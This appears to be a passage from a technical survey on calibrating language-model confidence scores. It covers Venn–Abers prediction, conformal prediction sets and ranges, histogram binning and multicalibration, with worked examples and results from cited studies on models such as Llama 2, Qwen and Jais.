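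1. Add the new answer to the calibration set with label 0, fit isotonic regression, and record the fitted value at the new answer's score. This value is p₀.
2. Change the label to 1, fit again, and record the new value, p₁.

Both numbers estimate the probability that the answer is right. Suppose a new answer with a score of 0.92 joins the five-answer example:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | New answer | Answer 4 | Answer 5 |
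|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Labels, if the new answer is wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted values | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Labels, if the new answer is right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted values | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With label 0, the right answer at 0.80 comes before two wrong ones, and the procedure merges all three into a block with one right answer. With label 1, only the answers at 0.80 and 0.90 merge, and the new answer keeps its value of 1. So p₀ is 1/3 and p₁ is 1. The gap is wide because one extra label has a large effect among five. In a block of 100 calibration answers with 70 right, p₀ would be 70/101 and p₁ would be 71/101, as long as the extra label did not change the block's boundaries.

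A user who needs a single probability can merge the pair:

$$p = \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1} = \frac{1}{1 - 1/3 + 1} = 0.6$$

This formula limits the regret under cross-entropy loss, which is the extra loss from using p instead of p₁ for a right answer or p₀ for a wrong one. At p = 0.6, the regret is ln(1/0.6) ≈ 0.51 if the answer is right and ln((2/3)/0.4) ≈ 0.51 if it is wrong. Any other value of p would increase one of these regrets. The same approach with squared error leads to the formula in *Random Forest Calibration* (2025), which gives 0.56.

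The merged probability is never exactly 0 or 1, because the block that determines p₀ contains at least one wrong answer (the new one, with its trial label) and the block that determines p₁ contains at least one right answer. Venn–Abers prediction therefore avoids the false certainty that isotonic regression can produce at either end of the scale.

### The exact guarantee

Let p_Y be the member of the pair that matches the true label, so it is p₁ if the new answer is right and p₀ if it is wrong. Vovk and Petej prove that this number is perfectly calibrated:

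$$E[Y \mid p_Y] = p_Y$$

For the proof, suppose we know the new answer's true label and fit the map once, with that label. Each block's fitted value is then the share of its answers, including the new one, that are right. By exchangeability, the new answer is equally likely to be any member of the pool, so if it falls in a block with a value of 1/2, it is right half the time.

A user does not know the label, so they cannot tell which of the two numbers is calibrated. Even without the label, the theorem implies that the overall accuracy lies between the expected values of p₀ and p₁. If the two are close, either one is a reasonable estimate.

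Probabilities can satisfy the guarantee without being informative. In *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, Van der Laan and Alaa (2025) consider binning with one answer per bin. The new answer is then alone in its bin, so the pair is always 0 and 1, and the member that matches the true label equals that label. That member is perfectly calibrated, but the pair gives the user no information. Van der Laan and Alaa also note that the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. With a particular set, the probabilities can be miscalibrated, although the error shrinks as the set grows.

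The interval from p₀ to p₁ is not guaranteed to contain the true probability that the answer is right. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) states that it is, but a simple case shows otherwise. Suppose 100 calibration answers have the same raw score, and answers with that score are right 70% of the time. If k of the 100 are right, the interval runs from k/101 to (k + 1)/101. It contains 0.70 only when k is exactly 70, which happens about 9% of the time. The interval is about 1 percentage point wide, while the standard error of the observed accuracy is 4.6 points. The interval's width measures how much one extra label changes the fit, so it is much too narrow to serve as a margin of error.

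Manokhin and Grønhaug tested 21 classifiers on yes-or-no prediction tasks with tabular data. On average, Venn–Abers prediction reduced cross-entropy loss by 14.2% and Platt scaling reduced it by 9.8%, while isotonic regression increased it slightly. Isotonic regression reduced the Brier score by 3.7%, almost as much as Venn–Abers did (4.1%). This pattern would be expected if the main benefit of Venn–Abers is avoiding probabilities of 0 and 1, which cross-entropy penalizes far more heavily than the Brier score does. Beta calibration, a parametric method with three fitted numbers, did nearly as well as Venn–Abers on both measures. The strongest classifiers seldom benefited from any correction.

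### Llama 2 on yes-or-no questions

Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, applied Venn–Abers prediction to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. They used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, each paired with a Wikipedia passage. One example is whether Air Force One travels with a fighter escort. They used 2,541 of the 12,697 questions for calibration and the other 10,156 for testing.

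The researchers took the model's probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token, so the model did not have to write anything. They used these probabilities either as computed over the whole vocabulary or rescaled to add up to 1. The label was 1 if the correct answer was "yes", so the corrected score is the probability that the correct answer is "yes". A corrected score of 0.3 means 70% confidence in "no".

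The researchers compared Venn–Abers prediction with temperature scaling over a wide range of temperatures. With whole-vocabulary probabilities, ECE was lowest at a temperature of about 1.8 and rose quickly on either side. With the two rescaled probabilities, the best temperature was about 33, which is high enough to turn 99% into 53%. When the researchers repeated the test with the "Yes" and "No" tokens that can occur inside a word, whole-vocabulary probabilities had a high ECE at every temperature. Venn–Abers prediction had a low ECE with both pairs of tokens at all temperatures above about 1 and left AUROC almost unchanged. It did similarly well when the model classified 9,484 film-review excerpts as positive or negative.

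Part of this stability follows from the mathematics. When only two tokens count, changing the temperature never changes which of two questions has the higher probability of "yes". Isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores, so the Venn–Abers result must be the same at every temperature. At very low temperatures, though, many scores round to 0 or 1, creating ties that probably contributed to the poor results at temperatures below 1. The researchers also refitted the map at each temperature, so the experiment does not show that a map fitted at one temperature works at another.

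Giovannotti and Gammerman compared Venn–Abers with temperature scaling, which cannot move a score past 0.5 and so cannot correct a model that answers "yes" too often. They did not test Platt scaling or ordinary isotonic regression, both of which can correct this bias. With 2,541 calibration questions, p₀ and p₁ would usually be close together, so isotonic regression alone might have done about as well as Venn–Abers.

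Researchers can apply Venn–Abers prediction to confidence scores for any kind of question by grading each answer as right or wrong, which supplies the yes-or-no outcome the method requires. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) extends the method to grades between 0 and 1.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses the ranking argument directly. For multiple-choice questions, it works as follows:

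1. Choose an error allowance α, such as 10%.
2. For each of n calibration questions, compute a nonconformity score, which is high when the correct answer fits the model's output badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold q, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new question, compute the same score for every option as if it were correct, and keep all the options that score at most q.

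With 99 calibration scores and an allowance of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. By the ranking argument, the correct option for a new question scores at or below this threshold with 90% probability. If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every option. The set can therefore exclude options only if there are at least 9 calibration questions for a 90% guarantee, or at least 99 for a 99% guarantee.

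If the threshold is 0.85, the set keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two.

The 90% is a rate across questions, not the chance that the first option is right or that a particular set contains the right answer. A set with all the options always contains the right answer, so the other sets can miss it more than 10% of the time without breaking the guarantee. Anyone who needs a probability for a single answer has to use a recalibration map or Venn–Abers prediction instead.

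The rate is also an average over calibration sets. With 99 calibration questions, the long-run coverage of a single threshold has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so 86% coverage would not be unusual. With 1,000 questions, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

Van der Laan and Alaa show that Venn–Abers and conformal prediction can both come from one procedure, which tries every possible outcome for the new example and recalibrates each time. With squared error as the loss, the procedure produces a set of calibrated averages, which are probabilities when the labels mark answers as right or wrong. With a quantile loss, it produces conformal ranges.

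### Stated ranges for estimation questions

A numerical question has too many possible answers to list, so conformal prediction adjusts a range instead. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Overconfident* using FermiEval, a set of estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition. One question asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the reference answer is 10¹³. The models had to give a range at a stated level of confidence, with both ends as whole powers of ten. The researchers used 500 questions for training and 500 for testing.

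The main models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, all inexpensive and from 2024 or 2025. Their 99% ranges contained the reference answer only about 65% of the time on average. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained 63% of the answers when the target was 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

To correct the ranges, Epstein and colleagues measured how far each calibration answer y fell outside the model's range from L to U:

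$$s = \max(L - y,\; y - U)$$

If the model gives a range of 10⁴ to 10⁶ and the answer is 10⁸, the score is 2. If the answer is 10⁵, the score is −1, because the answer is one power of ten inside the range. The threshold q comes from the sorted scores as before, and every new range becomes L − q to U + q. With q = 3, a range of 10⁴ to 10⁶ becomes 10¹ to 10⁹. After this adjustment, coverage was close to the target for all three models.

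A range can have high coverage without being useful, since a sufficiently wide range always contains the answer. The researchers therefore also used the Winkler score, which adds the range's width to a penalty of 2/α for each unit by which the answer falls outside it. Lower scores are better. At the 99% level, missing by one power of ten adds as much to the score as widening the range by 200 powers of ten. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini.

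| Target | Coverage, stated ranges | Coverage, token probabilities | Winkler score, stated ranges | Winkler score, token probabilities | Winkler score, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

Conformal adjustment had the best score at every level. Averaged over the three models, it lowered the score by 25% at the 90% level and 59% at the 99% level.

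For the token-probability columns, GPT-4o-mini gave a single power of ten instead of a range, and the researchers collected the most probable alternatives until their probabilities added up to the target. These ranges came much closer to the target coverage than the model's stated ranges did, which suggests that the token probabilities contained information about uncertainty that the stated ranges left out. But this method does not guarantee coverage, and its score at the 90% level was worse than that of the stated ranges.

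Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it had access to only part of its own distribution of plausible answers. If that part holds 65% of the probability, a range that covers 99% of it covers about 64% of the whole distribution (0.99 × 65%), and a range that covers 90% of it covers about 59%. That would explain why coverage barely rises with the target. The coverage figures roughly fit this idea, but they do not show whether anything like it happens inside the model.

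The conformal correction adds the same margin to every range, so it cannot widen the range more for questions that are harder for the model. Coverage figures don't reveal this weakness. With 500 calibration questions, the margin for 99% coverage is the fifth-largest score, so it also depends on a few extreme misses. The reference answers run from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰, so a few very bad guesses could add many powers of ten to every range.

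### Medical questions in Arabic and English

In a November 2026 study, conformal sets met their guarantee but were of little use for the weaker model. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested two open 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Jais-adapted-7B-chat, which its developers adapted for Arabic. The models answered 2,816 four-option English questions and 4,927 Arabic questions, most of which also had four options. The confidence score was the probability of the model's preferred option.

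Mariya split the questions at random 100 times, using a quarter to fit a temperature, a quarter to set the conformal threshold and half for testing. Coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target for both models, both languages and all three target levels, with or without temperature scaling. The table shows results after temperature scaling, with sets at the 90% level.

| Model and language | Accuracy | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling | AUROC | Average share of options in the set | Sets with one option | Sets with all options |
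|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56% | 0.388 | 0.068 | 0.734 | 63% | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43% | 0.487 | 0.035 | 0.646 | 78% | 5% | 40% |
| Jais, English | 37% | 0.244 | 0.042 | 0.600 | 86% | 1% | 55% |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 0.308 | 0.042 | 0.579 | 89% | 0.2% | 67% |

Randomly chosen sets would need to contain 90% of the options to reach 90% coverage. Jais's Arabic sets contained 89%, so they ruled out few options. Much of the coverage also came from sets that contained every option. Among the other sets, Jais's Arabic ones contained the right answer only about 70% of the time, and Qwen's English ones about 87%.

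The same results show that a score can have a low ECE and still be useless. After temperature scaling, Jais had a lower ECE than Qwen on the English questions, but its confidence was close to its overall accuracy on nearly every question, much like the constant scores discussed earlier. On Arabic questions, 98% of its scores fell into two neighbouring bins, with average confidence of 27% and 33%.

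The difference matters when a user keeps only the most confident answers. Keeping the top 20% reduced Qwen's error rate on English questions from 44% to 10%, but reduced Jais's error rate on Arabic questions only from 69% to 54%. Mariya recommends reporting AUROC (or error rates at different cutoffs) and set size alongside calibration error.

The two sets of questions come from different exams and cover different subjects, so these results do not show that either language is harder for the models. Jais also chose option C for 60% of the Arabic questions, although C was correct for only 24%. Counting only Latin option letters, and not their Arabic equivalents, reduced that share to 28.5% but barely changed Jais's accuracy or AUROC.

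### When the questions or settings change

The usual objection to conformal prediction is that it guarantees coverage only on average. Sets that include the correct answer for 80% of questions in one subject and 100% in another meet a 90% target if the two subjects are equally common. Coverage varied somewhat by subject in Mariya's study. Qwen's coverage was 78% on the 128 Arabic surgery questions, more than four standard errors below the target, but reached 96% in other subjects. Sets with one option, which users would be most tempted to trust, were right 87% of the time in English and 78% in Arabic. Using a separate threshold for each topic can give guarantees within topics, but each topic then needs its own calibration questions.

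Average coverage can also fall when the test questions differ from those used to set the threshold. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) set the threshold on one MMLU subject and tested it on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. They used 16 open models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen, all now old. Every model had pairs with coverage well below the 90% target, and for several models more than half of the pairs fell short.

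Their remedy gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. A small model turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a classifier learns to tell calibration questions from new ones. If the two groups are the same size and the classifier gives a calibration question an 80% chance of being new, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. At 20%, the weight is 0.25. The threshold then comes from the weighted scores, with some extra weight on an infinite score as a safeguard.

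This raised the median coverage of every model, with moderately larger sets, and helped most where ordinary conformal prediction had failed badly. The method needs a batch of new questions but no labels for them. Its guarantee is weaker, because coverage can fall below 90% by an amount that depends on how much the nonconformity scores differ between old and new questions. Nobody can measure that difference without labels. If the new questions look like the old ones but the model is worse at answering them, the weights will not correct the threshold.

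A change of settings can break the coverage guarantee even when the questions and the model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight models with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters under 12 combinations of temperature and quantization (storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory). The table shows average coverage with 4-bit weights, a temperature of 0.5 and a target of 90%.

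| Dataset | Calibrated with the same settings | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst of the other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (topic classification) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.85, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the four probabilities and rescales them, so 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 become about 0.83, 0.14, 0.02 and 0.01. The second option falls below the cutoff of 0.15, so the set shrinks to one option even though the model itself has not changed.

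Temperature was probably the main cause of the drop on MMLU-Pro, since average coverage hardly changed when the researchers averaged over all three levels of quantization. But the size of the effect varied widely between models and datasets. On a fourth dataset, where models choose actions on a phone, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. Coverage sometimes rose above the target after a change of settings. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple rule for predicting which changes do harm.

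If the settings may change after calibration, one proposed method is to compute a threshold for each combination of settings and use the largest. This provably keeps coverage at or above the target for every combination included, and in tests it restored coverage in nearly every case. However, it produces larger prediction sets and does not protect against settings left out of the calibration.

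## Histogram binning by topic of question and answer

Conformal sets can meet their target on average but miss it in one subject, and a recalibration map can fail in the same way. For example, it may lower a confidence of 90% to 70% when the right figure is 50% for law and 90% for geography. A simple remedy with histogram binning is to fit separate bins for each topic that has enough graded answers.

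### Equal-mass binning step by step

Zadrozny and Elkan proposed this form of histogram binning in 2001, a year before they proposed isotonic regression for calibration. With n graded answers and B bins, it works as follows:

1. Sort the answers by raw confidence score.
2. Place the boundaries so that each bin holds about n/B answers.
3. In each bin, compute the share of answers that are right.
4. Give each new answer the share for the bin that contains its raw score.

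For example, 1,000 graded answers might divide into five bins like this:

| Raw score | Up to 0.71 | 0.71–0.86 | 0.86–0.93 | 0.93–0.97 | Above 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 200 | 70 | 96 | 124 | 116 | 172 |
| Corrected score | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

A new answer with a raw score of 0.95 gets a calibrated confidence of 0.58, while one with a raw score of 0.90 gets 0.62. Isotonic regression would give both answers 0.60, which is probably better here, since the difference could easily be due to chance.

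The procedure uses the same answers twice, to place the boundaries and to estimate the accuracies. This looks risky, and some researchers split the calibration set to avoid it. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, prove that the split is unnecessary. Given two neighbouring boundaries, the answers between them behave like a random sample of new answers with scores in that range. Gupta and Ramdas leave the answers that sit exactly on a boundary out of the averages. With probability at least 1 − α, every corrected score is then within ε of the true accuracy in its bin, where

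$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2B/\alpha)}{2(\lfloor n/B \rfloor - 1)}}$$

The brackets mean rounding down. The result assumes only that calibration and test answers are independent draws from the same source. In the example, with α = 0.1, ε is 0.11. This is larger than the standard error in each bin, about 0.03, because the bound has to cover all five bins at once, whatever their true accuracies. For a randomized version of the method, Gupta and Ramdas also bound the ECE averaged over possible calibration sets by about √(B/2n), or 0.05 in the example.

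Avoiding the split saves data in practice. In a test on predicting default from credit-card records, the version without a split, using ten bins, needed about 500 calibration records to bring the error within 0.1 for 90% of predictions. The version with a split needed about 1,000.

As a rough guide, Gupta and Ramdas suggest 5 bins for 1,000 answers, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000, which keeps ε below 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06 respectively.

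The proof requires distinct scores, so the randomized version breaks ties at random, which barely loosens the bound. When many verbalized scores are tied, two answers with the same stated confidence can get different corrected scores purely by chance.

### Right on average, wrong on each topic

Suppose a model gives four answers a confidence of 0.8, and their chances of being right are 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. These average 0.8, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. But if the first two answers are about one topic and the last two about another, answers are right 65% of the time on the first topic and 95% on the second. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, use this example to argue that average calibration can mislead. Someone who asks only about the first topic gets overconfident answers, and underconfidence on the second topic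 doesn't help them. Jiang and colleagues had already listed calibration at a finer level than the whole dataset as future work in 2020.

The stronger condition that Manggala and colleagues propose is called QA-calibration. Let h be the confidence score, and let β be a fixed rule that assigns each pair of question q and answer a to one of a finite number of groups. The scores are QA-calibrated if

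$$E[Y \mid h = p,\; \beta(q,a) = s] = p \quad \text{for every confidence } p \text{ and group } s$$

The QA-calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when accuracy is computed separately for each score within each group:

$$\text{CE}(h;\beta) = E\bigl[\,\bigl|E[Y \mid h, \beta(q,a)] - h\bigr|\,\bigr]$$

In the four-answer example, the ordinary error is 0 and the QA-calibration error is 0.15. Groups work like extra bins, so the QA-calibration error is never lower than the ordinary one, and the two are equal if there is only one group.

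The paper's other example has two users. One asks about countries and gets two wrong answers, including that Hungary's currency is the lira. The other asks about politics and gets two right answers. All four answers have a confidence of 0.8, so the error is 0.8 for the first user and 0.2 for the second, and the QA-calibration error is 0.5. (The paper gives 0.5 as the ordinary error too, but by its own definition that should be 0.3, because half of all the answers are right.)

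### Sorting answers with a tree

The definition works with any grouping rule. Most questions arrive without a topic label, so Manggala and colleagues build the groups automatically:

1. A small language model, DistilBERT, turns each question and its answer into a list of 768 numbers. Pairs with similar meanings tend to get similar lists.
2. A kd-tree divides the pairs into groups. It splits them at the median of one of the 768 numbers, then splits each half at the median of another number, and so on. A tree of depth d has 2^d groups.
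3. Within each group, equal-mass histogram binning fits a map from raw to corrected confidence. The user sets a minimum number of answers per bin, b, and a group with 500 answers and b = 100 gets five bins.
4. A new answer goes down the tree to its group and gets a corrected score from that group's map.
5. If any number used for a split lies outside the range seen when building the tree, the answer gets its score from a map fitted to the whole calibration set.

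Building the tree requires no correctness labels, so it can use as many questions and answers as the model can produce. In the tests, very few answers needed the overall map.

The groups only roughly match topics. With a tree of depth 7 on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, one group was mostly about water and another about animals. A third seemed to contain sentences with a similar form, such as those beginning with "If" or "When". A tree of depth 7 has 128 groups, so the 60% of OpenBookQA that the researchers used for calibration would put only about 23 answers in each, too few for a single bin of 50.

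### A partly parametric variant

A second method tries to solve the shortage of answers by fitting a logistic model before binning. For an answer in group s with raw confidence h, the model is

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} = (B_0 + U_s) + (B_1 + V_s)\,h$$

B₀ and B₁ are the same for every group, while U_s and V_s adjust the curve's height and slope for group s. The model is hierarchical, so it estimates the adjustments together and keeps them small in groups with little data. A group with ten graded answers gets nearly the overall curve, but with a thousand its curve can be very different.

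The researchers fit this model on half of the calibration set. For the other half, they replace the correctness labels with the model's predicted probabilities, and histogram binning averages those predictions within each bin. These averages are less noisy than averages of the labels, which are all ones and zeros.

This variant is partly parametric because the logistic formula determines how confidence relates to accuracy within each group. The bins only reduce the formula's output to a limited number of values. The bins are set without using the real labels, so they cannot correct the formula's mistakes. The first method uses only the tree and the bins, without such a formula.

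### How many answers the guarantee needs

Manggala and colleagues extend the guarantee of Gupta and Ramdas to bins within groups. With N calibration answers in total and at least b in each bin, there are at most N/b bins. By a standard inequality, the chance that one bin is off by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2(b − 1)ε²). Multiplying by the number of bins and setting the result equal to α gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\bigl(2N/(b\alpha)\bigr)}{2(b-1)}}$$

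If the labels are true, then with probability at least 1 − α, every corrected score in every group is within ε of the accuracy of the answers with that score in that group.

The requirement is demanding. For N = 1,000 and α = 0.1, bins of 50 answers give

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 400}{98}} \approx 0.25$$

A corrected score of 0.7 could then mean an accuracy anywhere from 45% to 95%. Bins of 300 reduce ε to about 0.08, but then all the topics must share only three bins. The table uses the bin sizes the paper recommends for larger calibration sets.

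| Calibration answers | Answers per bin | ε at α = 0.1 | Bins available for all topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.25 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.08 | 3 |
| 5,000 | 400 | 0.08 | 12 |
| 20,000 | 500 | 0.08 | 40 |

Even 5,000 graded answers are enough for only four topics with three bins each. The actual errors will usually be smaller than ε, since the formula allows for the worst case. But a topic with too few answers weakens any guarantee of this type. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, make the same point about fixed partitions in general. Splitting at medians helps because it keeps the groups about equal in size.

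If the labels come from an imperfect grader, the bound becomes ε + ν, where ν is the largest gap between the average label and the true accuracy at any confidence level. Manggala and colleagues estimate that keeping the total error within 0.15 takes about 250 answers per bin with perfect labels and more than 1,000 if ν is 0.1.

### Results on five datasets

The experiments used MMLU, TriviaQA, SciQ, OpenBookQA and BigBench, with 4,835 to 20,320 questions per dataset. The models were Mistral and Gemma, open models from 2023 and 2024, which gave their confidence as a number or as a phrase from a list. The researchers used 20% of each dataset to build the tree, 60% to fit the maps, 10% to choose settings such as the depth of the tree, and 10% for testing. They repeated this with eight random splits.

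The table shows results for numeric confidence on MMLU. "Error" is the QA-calibration error, and lower is better. "Area" measures selective answering, where the system answers only if its confidence is above a threshold. It is the accuracy of those answers, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Method | Mistral, error | Mistral, area | Gemma, error | Gemma, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
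| No correction | 0.639 | 0.255 | 0.636 | 0.258 |
| Plain histogram binning | 0.352 | 0.132 | 0.352 | 0.144 |
| Platt scaling | 0.258 | 0.126 | 0.228 | 0.137 |
| Topic binning | 0.197 | 0.198 | 0.197 | 0.345 |
| Hybrid, hierarchical | 0.149 | 0.306 | 0.151 | 0.300 |
| Hybrid, one curve for all topics | 0.160 | 0.217 | 0.161 | 0.227 |

For Mistral, topic binning reduced the error from 0.639 to 0.197, and the hierarchical hybrid reduced it to 0.149. Results were similar for confidence phrases, where the hierarchical hybrid reduced the error from 0.532 to 0.160. One of the topic methods generally had the lowest error on the other datasets too. But topic binning, the only fully nonparametric one, did not always beat Platt scaling. For Gemma's confidence phrases on TriviaQA, its error was 0.268, compared with 0.211 for Platt scaling.

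Plain binning also lowered Mistral's area for selective answering from 0.255 to 0.132. This drop need not mean that binning made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, though merging scores into bins can do that. Platt scaling lowered the area to 0.126, and a logistic curve with a positive slope leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

A more likely cause is that the thresholds are absolute. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95. Every answer passes every threshold below 0.95, so the area is 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.29. If a map corrects every score to 0.30, no answer passes a threshold above 0.30. If accuracy counts as zero at those thresholds, the area falls to 0.09, although the corrected scores are perfectly calibrated and the order of the answers has not changed. A measure based on the share of answers rejected would avoid this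 problem.

The hierarchical hybrid raised the area to 0.306 even though it must have lowered most scores. It probably identified some groups in which the model was usually right and kept confidence high for them, which could benefit a user.

### Does topic explain the improvement?

In the last row of the table, the hybrid uses a single logistic curve that takes only the confidence score as input, and the bins average the curve's output. This version cannot correct for some topics being harder than others. Yet its error on MMLU is almost as low as the hierarchical version's, and on SciQ and TriviaQA its error is lower in all eight combinations of model and prompt. Most of the measured improvement must therefore come from something other than correcting for topic.

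Part of the measured error may come from how the researchers estimated it. Plain binning had an error of 0.486 for Gemma's phrases on SciQ. For scores that are calibrated on average, the QA-calibration error at confidence p is at most 2p(1 − p), and so never more than 0.5. The error could come close to that limit only if nearly every topic had all its answers right or all of them wrong. Real topics are unlikely to be so extreme, but a group with only one or two test answers often looks that way by chance.

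Small groups were hard to avoid because the test set was one sixth the size of the calibration set. A bin fitted on 60 answers would have about ten test answers. If the corrected score is 0.3 and the true accuracy is 30%, the accuracy observed on ten answers will still differ from the score by 0.11 on average. Manggala and colleagues also note that the estimate can be too low for methods with continuous output, such as Platt scaling, so those comparisons are uncertain too.

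The correctness labels are another weakness. Llama 3.1 produced them by judging whether each answer agreed with the reference. The researchers had tried a different grading prompt and found that it rejected too many right answers. Mistral's raw error on MMLU was 0.639. If nearly all of that gap was overconfidence, its accuracy was at most about 36%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been grading mistakes. If the grader is stricter on some topics than on others, topic maps will fit those differences and still score well, because the same grader labeled the test data.

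The comparison also favours the topic methods because the researchers score them on the same kind of groups used to fit the maps. When the researchers replaced the tree with another clustering method, or DistilBERT with another model, the hierarchical hybrid's error on OpenBookQA stayed between 0.232 and 0.246. This shows that the method does not depend on one way of forming groups, but they again scored each version on its own groups.

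### Groups that overlap

A kd-tree places each answer in exactly one group, and the groups stay the same when new kinds of questions appear. But a question can belong to several useful groups at once, such as mathematics, school-level questions and ambiguous questions. Separate maps for these groups would give one answer several corrected scores. Multicalibration requires a single score that is calibrated within every group, even if the groups overlap.

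Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, apply this idea to language models. They form groups by clustering similar questions or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it requires at least high-school knowledge. The basic procedure extends histogram binning:

1. Round the scores to a fixed grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on.
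2. For every combination of group and score, compute the gap between accuracy and confidence.
3. Find the combination where the squared gap, multiplied by the share of answers affected, is largest.
4. Shift the scores of those answers by the gap, and round again.
5. Repeat until the calibration error in every group is below a chosen limit, which is looser for small groups.

If mathematics answers with a score of 0.8 are right 60% of the time, the procedure changes their score to 0.6. A later correction for school-level questions may change some of these scores again. The procedure still ends, because each correction lowers the mean squared error on the calibration set by at least a minimum amount.

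When there are many overlapping groups, some corrections are based on very few answers and fit noise. Detommaso and colleagues therefore correct all scores above or below a cutoff together, using a logistic curve for each correction. They stop when a correction would affect too few answers or no longer helps on separate validation data. The logistic curves make this improved version partly parametric, like the hybrid.

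They tested four models from 2022 and 2023 with at most 13 billion parameters, using P(True) as the raw score. On MMLU, they fitted the method using groups based on a language model's yes-or-no answers, then evaluated it on groups based on the benchmark's own topics. This is a fairer test than scoring a method on the groups used to fit it. The table gives the average squared calibration error for five of the 16 topics.

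| Topic | No correction | Plain binning | One logistic curve | Basic multicalibration | Improved multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.126 | 0.048 | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Medicine | 0.062 | 0.055 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Mathematics | 0.159 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.056 | 0.023 |
| Political science | 0.079 | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| Religion | 0.089 | 0.033 | 0.068 | 0.081 | 0.064 |

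The improved method beat a single logistic curve on all 16 topics, but usually by very little. Plain histogram binning, which also ignores groups, was better than both on four topics. As in the experiments with the tree, most of the benefit came from fitting a smooth curve to all the answers. The basic procedure often did worse than that curve, probably because it overfit.

Better-chosen groups might improve calibration further. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) studied Qwen3-8B's answers after multicalibrating their confidence by topic, in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*. Among computer-security answers with confidence between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so the scores looked well calibrated. But accuracy was only 50.0% where the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers and 90.6% for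 the rest, though average confidence was almost the same in both groups.

Fedorova and colleagues then used a language model to add groups based on the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or checked a step independently. Adding these groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA and PopQA, compared with topic groups alone. Reasoning groups alone also improved calibration within topics, compared with a map that used no groups. This suggests that how the answering model reasoned predicted its errors better than the question's topic did. But the method requires visible reasoning and an extra model call to classify it.

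Someone still has to choose the groups. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Meta, lists this as one reason companies have made little use of multicalibration, along with the difficulty of running it on large datasets and possible harm to other performance measures. The paper's method does not require the user to specify groups.

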